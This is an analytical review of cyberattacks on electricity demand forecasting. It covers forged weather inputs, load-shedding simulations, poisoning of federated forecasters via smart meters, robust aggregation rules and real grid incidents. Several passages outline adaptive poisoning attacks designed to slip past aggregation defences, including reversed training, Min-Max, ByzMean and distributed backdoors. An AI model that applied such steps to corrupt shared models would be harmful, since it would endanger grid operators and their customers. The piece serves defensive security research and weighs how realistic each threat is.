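In a building, a controller uses the forecast to decide when to charge a battery or run a heat pump. Suppose a home will need 6 kWh during the expensive evening hours, but a distorted forecast predicts 4 kWh. The controller stores 4 kWh in the battery overnight at 10p per kWh, and the home buys the other 2 kWh in the evening at 30p per kWh, which costs 40p more than storing them overnight would have.

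A forecast that puts the hours in the wrong order can cost more than one with a large average error, because the controller then runs everything at the worst time. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) traces the effect of forged inputs from an electricity price forecaster to the production schedules of industrial plants. A "mirror" attack stayed closer to the original forecast and caused smaller price errors than an untargeted attack, so a plant that watched only the average error would find it harder to spot.

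An electricity supplier uses forecasts to buy power for its customers in advance, and pays a balancing price for any shortfall. A system operator, which runs the high-voltage grid, uses them for unit commitment, which means deciding a day ahead which generators to switch on and how much spare capacity to hold in reserve. Closer to delivery, economic dispatch sets the output of each running generator.

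Federated household forecasts are mainly useful to homes, suppliers and local networks. In their London study, Chen and colleagues cite federated forecasters for home energy management and for areas served by distribution transformers. A system operator has little reason to train a model across households because it can forecast its region's demand from metered totals at substations, which reveal nothing about individual homes.

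### Errors that add up instead of cancelling

Suppose a supplier adds up the forecasts for 10,000 homes, each with a typical error of 0.5 kW. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error of the total is 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 kW. Now suppose every forecast is also 0.05 kW too low. These errors don't cancel, so they make the total 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 kW too low.

| | Household RMSE | RMSE of the total |
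|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.500 kW | 50 kW |
| With the shared bias | 0.502 kW | 502 kW |

The bias makes the supplier's error ten times as large but raises the household RMSE by only 0.5%, which any researcher would put down to chance. If buying the missing power at the balancing price costs £50 more per MWh than buying it in advance, the supplier loses £600 a day, or 6p per home.

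The opposite can happen too. Sievers and colleagues found that poisoning raised household load error by up to 46%. In this example, the same rise would increase the error of the total from 50 to 73 kW if the added errors were independent across homes, but to about 5,300 kW if every home's forecast had the same added bias. Household RMSE would be the same in both cases. A shared model makes a common bias more likely because every home uses the same weights.

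Real forecast errors never cancel as neatly as in the first row of the table. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of records from over 180,000 customers in northern California. They forecast the demand of random groups of up to 100,000 homes, and fitted this formula to the error as a percentage of the group's average hourly load, W:

error = √(a/Wᵖ + c)

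The first term shrinks as the group grows, while c stays constant. For one of their hour-ahead models, the error falls from about 54% at 1 kWh to a floor of 2.1%. The average home used 1.05 kWh an hour, so the formula gives an error of 2.3% for 10,000 homes, or roughly 240 kW. The shared bias of 500 kW would more than double that error.

The bias would be easier to miss in a day-ahead forecast. *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) puts the error floor for day-ahead forecasts at 6.47%, and groups of a few hundred homes come close to it. For 10,000 homes, that is about 680 kW, and the bias would raise it by only a quarter, to about 840 kW. The supplier could still find a constant bias by averaging its signed errors. Over 30 days, independent daily errors of 680 kW average out to around 120 kW, so the 500 kW bias would stand out. A backdoor or a forged input that acts only on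 chosen days would not show up this way.

S&P Global reports that grid operators also tend to judge forecasts by average percentage error. It quotes one critic, Silverstein, who objects that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

### Forged temperatures and load shedding

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) examines what a system operator would do with distorted forecasts. Three of the four researchers had helped show that forged temperatures could shift forecasts of Swiss demand by hundreds of megawatts. They and a colleague fed such forecasts into two standard test grids, one with 14 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect) and one with 118. They scaled both grids to Swiss demand and gave each a generating capacity of more than one and a half times the yearly peak.

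The simulated operator first commits generators based on the day-ahead forecast, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. If those generators can't meet the actual demand, it sheds load, cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. The operator never had to shed load when no attack had distorted the forecast.

The attacker may aim to increase costs or cause load shedding. Raising the forecast makes the operator start generators it doesn't need, which wastes money. Lowering it is more dangerous, because too few generators are running when the real demand arrives. Hiding only the daily peak can also cause a shortage, since the running generators may be unable to increase their output fast enough.

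Chen and colleagues simulated 122 days on the 14-bus grid. When the attacker knew the network's layout and could change temperatures by up to 5°F, the operator had to shed load on more than 100 days. Altering the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the layout and picked buses at random caused load shedding on fewer days. For the 118-bus grid, the paper gives one example day, when altering five or ten local forecasts overloaded lines and caused some load shedding.

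The paper gives no figures for the added cost, although raising costs is one of the attacker's aims. It also counts days with load shedding without reporting how much demand went unserved, so a day on which the operator cut off 1 MW for an hour counts the same as a day of nationwide load shedding. The forecast for "a single bus" covers more than the phrase suggests, on average an eleventh of the country's demand, because the standard 14-bus grid has only 11 loads.

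The small reserve explains much of the result. At a demand of 8,000 MW, the 3% reserve is 240 MW, less than half the shift that a 1°F change caused in some hours. Lowering the forecast also shrinks the reserve, because the operator calculates it from the forecast. The grid had plenty of idle generators, but in the model, the operator can't start them after fixing the schedule. A real operator would see demand rising above the forecast during the morning and could call on fast-starting plants or imports, so these counts are probably closer to a worst case than to a prediction.

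### A small error at a bad moment

After a blackout, a much smaller forecast error can matter. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* simulates a 123-bus local network split into four microgrids, which reconnect customers in stages according to a load forecast. The attacker alters a few weather readings used to make that forecast.

One microgrid restored all its customers despite the attack, and two others failed to restore 1% and 22% of their load. In the fourth, four altered readings left 81% of the load without power, although the forecast was only 22 kW too low on a load of 2,844 kW. The same microgrid had absorbed a 21 kW error in the first stage, because its main inverters could still supply any amount up to their capacity. From the second stage on, a limit applied to how fast the inverters may change their output, and the microgrid could not absorb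 the 22 kW error.

In the simulation, a stage fails when no permitted equipment setting balances supply and demand. In practice, an engineer might reconnect fewer streets at a time, so much of the lost load would be restored late rather than not at all.

### Federated controllers under attack

Two federated experiments include a model of the physical system, though neither concerns household demand. *Adaptive Federated Learning to Optimize Integrated Flows in Cyber-Physical Data Centers* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that helps five data centres and a utility plan the next day's energy use. When one centre's reported consumption was off by 1,000 kW all day, costs rose by up to 8.6%, and planned and actual power differed by up to 24,000 kWh, which is 1,000 kW times 24 hours. Honest reports ranged from 9 to 400 kW, so even a crude limit would have caught this false report. The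 paper's encrypted cross-check detected every false value of 1 kW or more.

Liu and colleagues also tested poisoning during training. Under FedAvg, one hostile centre reduced the honest centres' average R² from 0.98 to 0.07, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When each centre accepted the shared model only if it improved results on that centre's own validation data, R² stayed at 0.98. Liu and colleagues didn't use the poisoned models in the energy plan, so the experiment measures only the effect of false reports on the plan, not that of poisoning.

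Haider, Podder and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, attacked a federated controller for electric-car charging. They simulated a transmission grid connected to six local networks, each with ten charging stations, and tested the attack against different detectors:

| Detector | Largest shift in load | Largest change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 193 MW | 0.029 Hz (figure) or 0.036 Hz (text) |
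| Fixed rules | 17 MW | 0.0025 Hz |
| Rules and an LSTM | not reported | 0.001 Hz |

Grid frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, falls when demand exceeds supply. Haider and colleagues say the undetected attack approaches critical stability thresholds. But automatic load shedding in North America usually begins at about 59.5 Hz or lower, a drop at least 14 times the largest change in the table. The 193 MW figure is also hard to explain, because 60 stations rated at no more than 1 MW each can't draw more than 60 MW together.

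### How much can an operator correct?

A forecasting attack is easier to contain than a sudden change in demand because an error in a day-ahead forecast usually emerges over hours. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the grid's defences depend on how quickly demand changes. If the change happens within a second, the grid has only the inertia of its spinning machines to resist it. Batteries can respond to a change that takes tens of seconds, and the operator can bring other generators online if it takes more than several minutes.

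The same paper gives an example of a useful forecast. When England beat Germany at football in the Euro 2020 tournament, British demand jumped by 1 GW at half-time and 1.6 GW after the match. Forecasters had expected such surges, so the operator had hydroelectric plants ready. A corrupted forecast could leave an operator without that warning.

The national grid's size also protects it. Lakshminarayana and colleagues estimate that only a sudden change of hundreds of megawatts would endanger a power grid. A shared bias of 0.05 kW per home would need four million homes to reach 200 MW. Operators must also be able to lose any single generator or transmission line without interrupting supply. The capacity they hold for this can also cover a forecast error, unless a failure happens at the same time. Local networks don't have to meet this standard, so a biased household forecast is more likely to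 overload a neighbourhood transformer than to bring down the national grid.

Independent forecasts help only if their inputs are independent, because two models that use the same forged weather feed will produce similar forecasts. A measured total is better evidence. *Federated Learning Forecasting for Strengthening Grid Reliability and Enabling Markets for Resilience* (2024) describes a design in which the operator responds to an attack by comparing the metered power at a substation with the forecast, and then relies more on local generators and flexible demand. This design assumes that the forecast is sound and the attack is on the network, so a poisoned forecaster could trigger a response to a network attack that never happened. Lakshminarayana and colleagues also point out that many local networks have few sensors.

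Winter Storm Elliott tested these protections in the United States in December 2022, without any attacker. Most short-term forecasts in the affected area underestimated peak demand, according to MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* reports that PJM's first forecast of the 23 December peak was 14% too low, an error comparable to the larger ones in the Swiss study. In Texas, ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) describes weather forecasts that changed significantly from one run to the next, which changed the demand forecast too. A forged change of a few degrees would be hard to notice among genuine revisions of that size.

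Operators cut off a total of 5 GW of demand at different times during the storm, Power Magazine reports, but PJM cut off none. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributed one utility's blackouts to failed generators, curtailed imports and the withdrawal of shared emergency capacity. Regulatory staff in South Carolina did include underestimated demand among the failings they found at Duke Energy, whose blackouts affected about 500,000 customers, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems 'still likely'*. Large forecast errors thus made a shortage worse where power plants were failing, but did not cause blackouts everywhere they occurred.

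### Simulated blackouts and asserted ones

In research on hacked appliances, predictions of a blackout can depend heavily on what the simulation leaves out. *BlackIoT* (2018) reported that an attacker who switched many high-powered devices on or off at once could in the worst cases cause large-scale blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated such attacks on a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses, adding the automatic load shedding and the time delays of protective equipment that earlier simulations lacked. Even when the attacker controlled more than eight million air conditioners, the grid split into separate islands or shed some load but did not collapse. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) countered that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can pick the time and place at which it is least stable, so existing protections are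 less reassuring than the 2019 results suggested.

All three studies concern real changes in demand, which are faster and harder to correct than a wrong forecast. Research on federated demand forecasting provides less evidence of effects on the grid. Husnoo and colleagues, Sievers and colleagues and Wahyud measured forecast error or accuracy and did not connect their models to a simulated grid. Abbasi and colleagues mention instability as an extreme result of forecast errors, but only to explain why accurate forecasts matter, and they report no experiment showing it. Haider and colleagues simulated a grid and call the effects of their attack cascading, but they report no blackout or load shedding.

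In the two simulations where forged forecasts left customers without power, the forecasters were centrally trained and the attacks came through weather data. Neither simulation shows what poisoned household updates would do. To find out, researchers would have to add up a poisoned federated model's forecasts and use the total to run a simulated local network whose operator can read the feeder's meter and correct the plan during the day.

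## Which threat assumptions do the studies make, and how realistic are they?

The table compares the attackers in the main experiments on energy data. The last two studies attacked forecasters trained in one place.

| Study | Clients and data | Hostile share | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's access | Coordination | Server or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husnoo and colleagues | 10 clients, shuffled data from 210 Australian homes | 10–40% | Training method and model design | Training data, updates or both | In one test | Honest, adds up encrypted votes |
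| Sievers and colleagues | 20 Australian homes in clusters of two or five | 50% or 20% | A stand-in model trained on clean readings | Training data | None, one attacker per cluster | Honest |
| Wahyud | 50 simulated devices, synthetic data | 10–100% | Not described | Training or live inputs, never both | Not described | Honest, compares updates |
| Manzoor (clustering rule) | 10 pieces of one regional load series | Up to 50% | None needed | Updates | All reverse signs | Honest, compares updates |
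| Dong and colleagues | 30 similar households | 10% | None needed | Updates | All add the same number | No central server |
| Telila and colleagues (anomaly detection) | 19 Canadian homes | 10–47% | Full | Training data or live inputs | All use the same method | Honest |
| Shi and colleagues | Readings from US regions, Romania and single customers | Some meters | Can query the model, knows the defence | Live inputs | One attacker runs all hacked meters | Honest, sees all readings |
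| Chen, Tan and Zhang | Swiss national demand | No meters | Full, or by queries or a substitute model | Weather inputs | Not needed | Honest |

Every federated study in the table assumes the attacker controls at least 10% of the clients, and none has more than 50 clients. In a fleet of a million meters, an attacker with a 20% share would control 200,000 devices.

### How many devices could an attacker control?

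Earlier studies of attacks on a model's overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that shares this high are unrealistic for large federated systems. They propose upper limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for falsified updates, or 1,000 and 100 meters in a million. They base these limits on surveys and conversations with experts, not on counts of hacked devices.

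The main argument against assuming that an attacker controls a large share of devices is cost. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or hide code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software, when the same engineers could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

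Buying meters would be even less practical, because a utility knows which meters it installed and where, and could refuse updates from any others. A customer can tamper with their own meter, but would then control only one client.

A low share of hostile clients does less harm in a large system partly because the server picks only a few clients per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of the fleet is hostile, about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. If 20% is hostile, only about one round in 70,000 has no hostile clients. In most small simulations, every client takes part in every round, including the hostile ones.

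A low share also makes simple defences sufficient. Norm-bounding shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, then averages as usual. Suppose honest clients all send +1 for a weight, the limit is 2, and hostile clients send −2. If s is the hostile share, the average is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−2) = 1 − 3s

This gives 0.97 at 1% and 0.4 at 20%. Above one third, the average turns negative and the weight moves the wrong way.

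In experiments on images and shopping records, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm-bounding, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept accuracy loss below one percentage point in most settings when up to 1% of clients were hostile. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

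The results for plain averaging are less clear. The handwriting benchmark losses given earlier, two points from poisoned data and ten from falsified updates, are from the paper's introduction. Its results section instead reports about five points from poisoned data and two from falsified updates. So we can't tell from this benchmark which attack is worse at these shares, though neither stopped the model from learning.

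Poisoned data did so much damage only because each hostile client trained on about 20,000 examples, while an honest client had about 20. Capping each client's data removed most of the effect. Such a cap would be easy to set for meters, since a half-hourly meter produces 17,520 readings in a non-leap year.

Grid studies that appeared after this critique have mostly kept the high shares. They include the experiments by Husnoo, Sievers, Telila and their colleagues, and by Wahyud.

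### When many meters fail together

The cost argument assumes that an attacker has to buy or break into devices one by one. But meters from the same maker often run the same firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) and may receive updates from the same server. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many devices at once.

Suppose one maker supplies 20% of a utility's meters, and each year there is a one in 200 chance that someone takes over its update server. The average compromised share is 0.2 / 200 = 0.1%, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for poisoned data. But the share is zero in nearly every year and 20% in a year when someone takes over the server. In such a year, a defence built for the average would face 200 times as many compromised meters as it was designed for.

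If the maker had supplied 40% of the meters and the server picked 50 clients at random, the attacker would hold a majority, and so control even the median, in about one round in 17.

A recent flaw in solar equipment shows that one break-in can reach this many devices. Jendrischik (2026), in *Sungrow-Cloud*, reports that a security researcher got past the password check on the online platform of Sungrow, a Chinese maker of inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, and worked up from customer accounts to Sungrow's own administrator accounts. About 470,000 European solar installations connect to the platform, and an administrator could start or stop them or install new firmware. Sungrow fixed the flaw within a day and says nobody else exploited it. Still, at $25 per device, the same number of clients would have cost almost $12 million.

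Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider who could control a double-digit share of clients, such as someone at the company that makes the app. They set this case aside because the insider could probably control the training server too, and no aggregation rule helps then. This reasoning fits a phone app, where one company usually runs both the app and the server, and it would also fit a meter maker that ran the training itself. But if a utility ran the server and bought meters from several makers, a break-in at one maker would give the attacker control of many clients but not the server. Robust aggregation could help in that case, and the high shares in the simulations would be realistic.

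Buying from several manufacturers limits the damage only if their products don't share a weakness. The US government's alert on an attack in Poland, reprinted in *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, warns that factory-set passwords are a problem "not limited to specific vendors". The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on American and British utilities that began with one vendor's industrial controllers and spread to several vendors' equipment.

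### What the Polish attack shows about poisoning

The best-documented coordinated attack on distributed energy equipment took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, each farm had a firewall that was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. Companies in the industry often use the same passwords at many sites. Behind the firewalls, many devices still had factory-set passwords.

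The attackers erased the files on some controllers and loaded corrupted firmware onto others, which then restarted endlessly. At least part of this was automated. The farms lost contact with the local grid operators but kept generating. CERT Polska concludes that Poland's power system would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped generating.

A second report, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, describes an attack on a smaller heat and power plant on the same day. The attackers reached it from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Any device on the network could contact any other. The attackers found a controller with a factory-set password, explored the plant's systems for a week and then shut down its steam turbine. Staff restored it before customers lost heat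 or power. CERT Polska found that this network setup was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. If a utility connected its meters this way, an attacker with one meter could contact the rest.

The reports describe no falsified readings or tampering with a forecasting model. CERT Polska calls the December attacks purely destructive, whereas a poisoner needs the devices to keep working and look normal. If an attacker destroyed a fifth of the meters in a federated system, those meters would drop out of the average.

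The attackers did, however, have the access that poisoning requires. Someone who can replace a device's firmware can alter its stored readings, its updates and its live inputs, whereas most of the studies in the table assume access to only one or two of these. The attackers also had time, as they were active in the smaller plant's network for 11 days. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, 100 rounds of training would take less than three hours, but a utility that ran one round a night would need more than three months.

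Attackers with this much control may have little reason to poison a forecast, because they could switch off inverters directly. Similarly, the hypothetical phone hackers described by Shejwalkar and colleagues could commit bank fraud instead. Poisoning makes more sense for attackers who want to stay hidden, profit from wrong forecasts, or control only devices that measure power and cannot switch it.

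Other incidents also involve access or disruption:

- Bosch (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*, reports that an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. This shows that many devices that consume electricity can fail together.
- Jones (2026), in *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*, describes an attack that shut a small British power facility for four days in July. It affected only one site.
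- Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, cites court records of a campaign that used hacked internet-connected devices against US power companies and others for years. Running such devices for a long time is therefore within a state's means, whatever it costs.

Attackers have many potential targets. *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* (Casey, 2026) covers commercial systems that outsiders can reach online, though they cannot necessarily control them. According to a Danish report covered in Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026), small private solar installations are especially vulnerable.

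### Does any utility train forecasts on its meters?

An attacker can poison a federated forecaster only if a utility trains one. Zhang and colleagues survey many federated designs for the grid but name no utility that uses one to forecast demand on its customers' meters, though some utility may do so without having published anything about it. They describe a wide gap between research and practice. The meters themselves are limited, and utilities would have to fit the training into a mix of old and new equipment with different communication protocols. Federated learning is already in commercial use elsewhere, and Shejwalkar and colleagues list Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank.

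It is hard to call any threat model realistic for meters, because that depends on design choices that utilities have not yet made public. These include whether the clients are individual meters, neighbourhood computers or whole companies, and whether the utility or a vendor runs the server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider falsified updates impractical when the clients are companies, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and remain there throughout training. They regard large data thefts, by contrast, as short-lived. The Polish case weakens this argument. At the larger heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March to July 2025 and again late in the year. It could not confirm that the same attacker was responsible both times, but the attacker in December had privileged accounts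 with access to the organisation's systems. The plant's security software then blocked the attempt to destroy its data. If ten such companies trained a forecaster together, one compromised company would be 10% of the clients.

### What would the attacker know?

Grid researchers have studied evasion more than poisoning because they assume training is secure, according to Agah and colleagues. That assumption suits a utility that trains a model on its own computers, but not federated learning, where part of the training takes place in customers' homes.

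Studies of poisoning often give the attacker too much knowledge. In the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own. Zhang and colleagues note that secure aggregation normally hides the honest updates of the current round, so a real attacker would have to estimate them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker practical. One alters the data on its devices once, before training, and never sees the shared model. The other breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and changes its updates from round to round. The first kind needs fewer resources per device, so it could control more devices.

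The household attacker in the study by Sievers and colleagues resembles the first kind, since it poisons only data and relies on a stand-in forecaster. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a data poisoning attack became weaker when the stand-in had a different design from the real model. The learned noise in the household study might also do less damage if the attacker guessed the forecaster's design wrongly.

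The choice of data can also make a defence look better than it is. In Husnoo and colleagues' tests, sign voting did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked, but their clients were all alike because the data had been shuffled. Shejwalkar and colleagues report results for 1,000 clients with different collections of photographs, where sign voting reached only 35.1% accuracy, against 86.6% for the plain average. Krum reached 46.9%, while multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy. For a utility with varied households, sign voting might reduce accuracy more than an attack would.

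### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because secrets leak. The falsified updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues designed follow this principle:

1. The attacker trains the shared model in reverse, so that its error on honest data rises.
2. It takes the resulting change in the weights as a draft of the forged update.
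3. It runs the server's aggregation rule on its own computer with different sizes of this update, and sends the size that moves the result furthest from the honest average.

Against norm-bounding, the best size is exactly the limit, which is why the hostile clients in the earlier example send −2 and not −19.

Zhang and colleagues describe other attacks built to pass specific checks. The "Min-Max" attack limits the distance between its forged update and any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates. In the earlier collusion example, where the six honest values range from 0.4 to 1.6, the lowest forgery allowed is 0.4, the value the colluders chose.

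The "ByzMean" attack splits the hostile clients into two groups. Suppose the six honest updates average 1.0 and four clients are hostile. Two of them send 0.4. The other two send −1.4, which brings the average of all ten to

(6 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 1.4) / 10 = 0.4

A filter that measured each update's distance from this average would score the two forged updates of 0.4 as normal and the honest household's update of 1.6 as more suspicious. Wahyud's filter gives less weight to updates that lie far from the rest, so it could have this weakness, depending on how it measures distance.

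Some defences are designed to detect collusion. FoolsGold, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, reduces the weight of clients whose updates closely resemble each other. This could catch thousands of meters running the same malicious firmware. An attacker who knew about the check could make each meter's update slightly different, or divide the attack among the meters, as in the "distributed backdoor" attack, where each client plants only part of the trigger.

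Grid studies rarely test adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues find that most of these studies still use methods from centralised machine learning. Manzoor's clustering rule and the filters used by Rong and colleagues were tested against attackers who did not try to disguise their updates. Shi and colleagues tested no attack designed to evade their detector. Zizzo and colleagues did test an adaptive attacker, but on image classifiers.

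Designing an adaptive attack may take more computation than a meter has. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that such attacks might require stronger edge devices or a well-equipped attacker who directs many simple devices. The second case is more worrying for a utility, because the attacker could compute the forged updates elsewhere and use the hacked meters only to send them.

Even when Shejwalkar and colleagues tuned their attacks to each aggregation rule, the attacks had almost no effect at the tiny shares of compromised clients that the researchers call practical. For meters, adaptive attackers are mainly a danger after a common-cause failure, when they could control enough clients to exploit what they know about the defence.

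### Assumptions that help the defender

Several defences need data that the attacker has never touched. In FLTrust, another method in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the server trains a reference model on a small trusted dataset and favours client updates that point in a similar direction to the reference update. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the reference update for two weights is (1, 1) and a household with solar panels honestly sends (1, −0.5), the cosine is about 0.32. A forged update of (1, 0.2) scores 0.83 and would have more influence than the honest one.

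The trusted data must therefore represent all kinds of households, but federated learning is meant to spare the utility from collecting household readings. The utility could pay volunteers to share theirs, but the volunteers might not be representative. A related assumption is that the server has unlabelled data from the whole population, which Zhang and colleagues say is often impractical.

Local retraining and the repair method of Shi and colleagues use each customer's own history, which must also be clean. Data from before the break-in is safest, but the operator may not know when the break-in happened. One of the Polish plants had suspicious activity nine months before the attack. At the other, the company first blamed the stoppage on maintenance contractors.

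The trimmed mean and Krum also depend on the operator not underestimating the number of hostile clients. Suppose 100 clients take part and the operator trims the ten highest and ten lowest values of each weight. If 20 clients collude on a low value, trimming removes ten of their values and ten honest high ones. The colluders' other ten values remain among the 80 that the server averages. An estimate based on past break-ins would be far too low after an attack on a meter maker's update server.

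Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already protected its system against ordinary hacking. For meters, this would include checking a digital signature before installing new firmware, so that a device accepts only software from its maker. Some of the Polish controllers supported this check, but CERT Polska found that none of them had it switched on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because a known flaw allowed attackers to bypass it.
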